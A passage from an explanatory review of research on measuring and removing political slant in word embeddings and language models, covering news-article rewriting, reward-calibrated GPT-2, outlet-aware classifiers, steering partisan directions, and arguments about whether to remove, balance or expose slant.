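Instead of changing the vectors, one can use them to change the text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Political Depolarization of News Articles Using Attribute-aware Word Embeddings*, built a program that replaces partisan words in news articles. They trained it on about 360,000 articles from 22 outlets, published between May 2018 and May 2019. Each word has a main vector plus adjustments for the outlet's politics and the article's topic:

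$$E(w)=E_{\text{main}}(w)+E_{\text{ideology}}(w)+E_{\text{topic}}(w)$$

"Illegal" therefore has a liberal, a neutral and a conservative version in articles about immigration, and three more in articles about crime. The program flags a word as partisan if its three versions are further apart than average for the topic. By this rule, a large share of common words will always count as partisan, even if the reporting is fair. For each flagged word, the program finds the 20 closest words in the neutral version that have the same part of speech. It then tries different combinations of these words as replacements to find one that lowers the partisanship score but keeps most of the original wording.

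Liu and colleagues ran the program on 1,100 articles from liberal and conservative outlets, and a separate classifier labelled the articles before and after:

| Classifier's label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 408 | 131 |
| Neutral | 163 | 789 |
| Conservative | 529 | 180 |

The number of articles the classifier labelled partisan fell by two-thirds, from 937 to 311. But the classifier learned from the same articles and outlet labels as the embedding, so words borrowed from "neutral" outlets should make it more likely to label an article "neutral", whether or not a reader would notice any difference.

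Human readers noticed a much smaller change. The researchers showed 161 Americans the original and rewritten paragraphs without saying which was which. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average bias rating across the 11 topics fell from 4.46 to 4.11 for the automatic version, and to 4.18 when a person chose among the program's suggestions. In each case, the change was significant for only five topics. The paper's abstract reports more favorable results, with success rates of 78.3% for the automatic version and 90.1% with human help, but participants rated success only after learning which paragraphs had been edited.

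About 79% of participants agreed that the versions had the same meaning, and 75% that they had the same political view. But meaning can get lost. In the paper's own example, "Ten illegal aliens" arrested by the Border Patrol become "Ten immigrants", which drops the information that they were in the country illegally.

A later system, described in *Multimodal Political Bias Identification and Neutralization* (2025), made a worse mistake when it replaced "discharged" with "graduate" in a sentence about someone leaving the armed forces. The paper concludes that most of the system's replacements weren't synonyms.

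### Rewarding neutral text

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Political Bias in Language Models Through Reinforced Calibration*, changed how GPT-2 selects words. Their program adjusts the model's internal state at each step to increase a reward. One version rewards a next word that is far from both a list of 250 liberal words and a list of 250 conservative words, and equally far from each. The other rewards text that a classifier rates as equally likely to be liberal or conservative. A penalty keeps the new word probabilities close to GPT-2's original ones.

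They tested it with prompts such as "I am from Texas. I think". Their measure of indirect bias compares the classifier scores of texts about one group, such as strongly Republican states, with the scores of texts about all the groups together. Direct bias compares the results for prompts that mention liberal or conservative views. The table also gives the results for two simpler methods, which replace listed words with similar ones from an ordinary embedding or from one trained to be politically neutral:

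| Method | Indirect bias | Direct bias | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered GPT-2 | 1.313 | 1.074 | 28.7 |
| Replacement, ordinary embedding | 1.296 | 0.899 | 33.8 |
| Replacement, neutral embedding | 1.170 | 0.945 | 41.3 |
| Reward from word lists | 0.631 | 0.590 | 63.7 |
| Reward from a classifier | 0.339 | 0.289 | 62.5 |

Replacing single words with neutral ones reduced indirect bias by only 11%, so most of the measured slant was not in the listed words.

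Both kinds of reward more than doubled perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Most of the increase came at the weakest setting. For prompts about policy, that setting raised perplexity from 31 to 74 but lowered indirect bias only from 0.78 to 0.68. The strongest setting lowered bias to 0.36, with a perplexity of 84. However, the model that measured perplexity was trained on GPT-2's unaltered output, so any change of style would look like a loss of fluency. In a test with 170 people, readers rated the texts from the classifier version as easier to read than the originals (4.93 against 4.33 out of 7).

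The same readers saw a smaller reduction in bias than the automatic measures suggest. Their average rating fell from 4.72 to 4.25 for the classifier version and 4.15 for the word-list version. Indirect bias also measures only differences between groups. If GPT-2 wrote equally liberal texts about every state, its indirect bias score would be zero.

### Adding outside knowledge

Kamal, Hartford and colleagues (2023) use "bias" differently in *Learning Unbiased News Article Representations*. They wanted to stop a classifier of political leaning from relying on the style of the outlets in its training data, which was also a problem for the Slovenian classifier. Using 37,554 articles from 389 outlets, their BERT classifier was correct 74.9% of the time when they split the articles at random into training and test sets, but only 51.6% when the test articles came from outlets that weren't in the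 training set.

To each article's vector they added a vector for the outlet's Wikipedia page, and another for the article's topics, which they took from a word2vec model trained on presidential debates. These are the results for unseen outlets:

| Information given to BERT | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Article | 51.6% |
| Wikipedia page only | 56.2% |
| Article and Wikipedia page | 68.5% |
| Article, Wikipedia page and topics | 73.0% |

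The classifier worked better with the outlet's Wikipedia page alone than with the article alone, perhaps because such pages often describe an outlet's politics. It may therefore be relying on information about the publisher rather than the article's content, which is close to what the researchers wanted to prevent.

The method is also fragile. With a different way of compressing the topic vectors, accuracy was only 58.7%. With DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the extra information reduced accuracy from 49.7% to 32.3%. The other scores for that model match those from giving every article the same label.

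### Political directions inside language models

Large language models also have internal political directions, and researchers can project these out or push the models' internal vectors along them. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) examined the attention heads of three open models, the components that control which earlier words a model draws on, and found that similar political perspectives lie close together in the models' internal vectors. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) shifted models' political answers in several languages with a simple change to such vectors.

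In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) looked for a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The simplest candidate, the average Republican vector minus the average Democratic one, ranked a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one 71.5% of the time. A direction learned by a classifier at the same layer did so 94.5% of the time. Many studies of word embeddings build their political axes by subtracting averages, so they may also be missing much of the political information.

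Tam then projected out the learned direction while the model was generating text. Given a prompt about Bernie Sanders, the model produced a plain biographical description. But it still completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", and its text about repealing Obamacare still leaned left. Tam concludes that removing the direction weakens partisan content without guaranteeing neutrality. The published examples omit the unaltered model's answers, so they don't show how much the removal changed.

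Pushing the model along the direction had more effect. When pushed to the right, the model completed the sentence about Medicare for All with "be a nightmare for taxpayers" and an invented quotation from a Republican congressman. It invented statements by Democrats and public-health experts when pushed to the left. Steering a model to offset its slant therefore risks adding false evidence for the other side.

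Xia, Tang and Li (2026), in *Ideology as a Problem*, avoid changing the model's internal vectors. Their method adjusts only the final scores, called logits, when a model labels a tweet as left, centre or right. It computes two numbers from the model's internal vector: *s* for direction and *g* for how far to move towards the centre. The new scores are

$$\hat z_L=z_L-s-\tfrac{1}{2}g,\qquad \hat z_C=z_C+\mu g,\qquad \hat z_R=z_R+\mu s-\tfrac{1}{2}g$$

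Suppose the original scores are 2 for left, 1 for centre and 1 for right. If *s* is 0.6, *g* is 0.8 and μ is 0.5, the scores become 1.0, 1.4 and 0.9, so the label changes from left to centre.

Xia and colleagues learned these numbers from 20% of the labelled tweets on each of 12 issues. Before the correction, one of the two models they tested, Qwen, labelled almost everything as left. The F1 score below gives equal weight to all three labels, so a model can't do well on it by always choosing the most common one:

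| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44.9% | 65.9% | 36.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.0% | 66.8% | 37.4 | 50.8 |

Part of the improvement comes from having labelled examples. BERTweet, a smaller model trained on labelled tweets in the usual way, reached 62.5% accuracy and an F1 of 41.7.

Xia and colleagues state that the correction doesn't harm the model's general abilities. This is plausible because the correction affects only three scores, but that also means it doesn't reduce slant in the model's ordinary writing. They fitted the method to human labels rather than aiming for neutrality, so fitting it to a conservative annotator's labels would make the model's output match them.

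### Remove it, balance it or leave it visible

The best argument for removing slant is that the people it affects usually can't see it and didn't choose it. Someone who searches for "death tax" may only want to know how the tax works. Gonen and Goldberg worry about software that picks up indirect signs of gender in job applications. An employer's program could similarly learn to mark down applications that contain phrases typical of one party's supporters.

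The main objection is that someone has to decide what counts as neutral, and that choice is political. In the news-rewriting program, an outlet counts as neutral if a survey found that its audience was politically mixed, but such an outlet can still use slanted language. Liu and colleagues' paper describes changing "illegal immigrants" to "undocumented immigrants" as softening the tone without changing the message, but in the tweets Guo and colleagues studied, "undocumented immigrant" was typical of Hillary Clinton's followers. Many conservatives would say that "undocumented" plays down a breach of the law, while many liberals would say that "illegal" condemns a whole person for one act.

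Supporters of removal can reply that doing nothing is also a political choice, because it leaves in place the slant of whoever wrote most of the training text.

Balancing the sources avoids having to find a neutral word for everything. A developer can train on equal amounts of text from each side, or a search engine can show articles from both, and each side keeps its own arguments and vocabulary. But someone still has to decide which sides to include and how much space each deserves. Equal shares can also mislead when the evidence mostly supports one side. Balanced training text doesn't guarantee balanced output either. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-2 leaned right after training on a balanced set of articles.

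Saveski, Beeferman and colleagues (2021), in *Engaging Politically Diverse Audiences on Social Media*, tried to balance the audience instead. They argue that automatic rewriting gives journalists too little flexibility, so they built a tool that gives advice. Given a draft tweet, it predicts how evenly the people who share it will be split between left and right. They trained it on 566,000 tweets from news outlets and tested it with *Frontline*, an American documentary series. In seven of ten advertising experiments, the tweet the tool scored higher reached a more politically mixed audience. Ten coin tosses would give seven or more heads about 17% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence.

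Researchers who study the media have a good reason not to remove slant, because they want to measure it. Bianchi and colleagues used word vectors to compare two newspapers' attitudes to Silvio Berlusconi, and removing the slant first would have erased the difference. *Detecting Polarized Topics Using Partisanship-aware Contextualized Topic Embeddings* (2021) goes further and trains a language model to recognise partisanship, partly to help journalists spot growing disagreements and write more balanced coverage. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) uses the political patterns in language models to reconstruct how different social groups vote.

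A second argument for keeping the slant visible applies to engineers too. After projection, the usual test for bias gives a score of zero, even though a classifier can still recover most of the information. That score may lead an engineer to stop checking. An engineer who knows that the vectors are slanted can test the finished system and correct its output.

Storing politics separately might satisfy both groups. With vectors like those of Xiao and colleagues, a search engine could ignore the number reserved for politics and a researcher could study it. But some political information might remain in the other numbers. Gonen and Goldberg also tested an embedding meant to confine gender to one number, and with that number left out, a classifier still identified the original gender of 96.5% of strongly gendered words.
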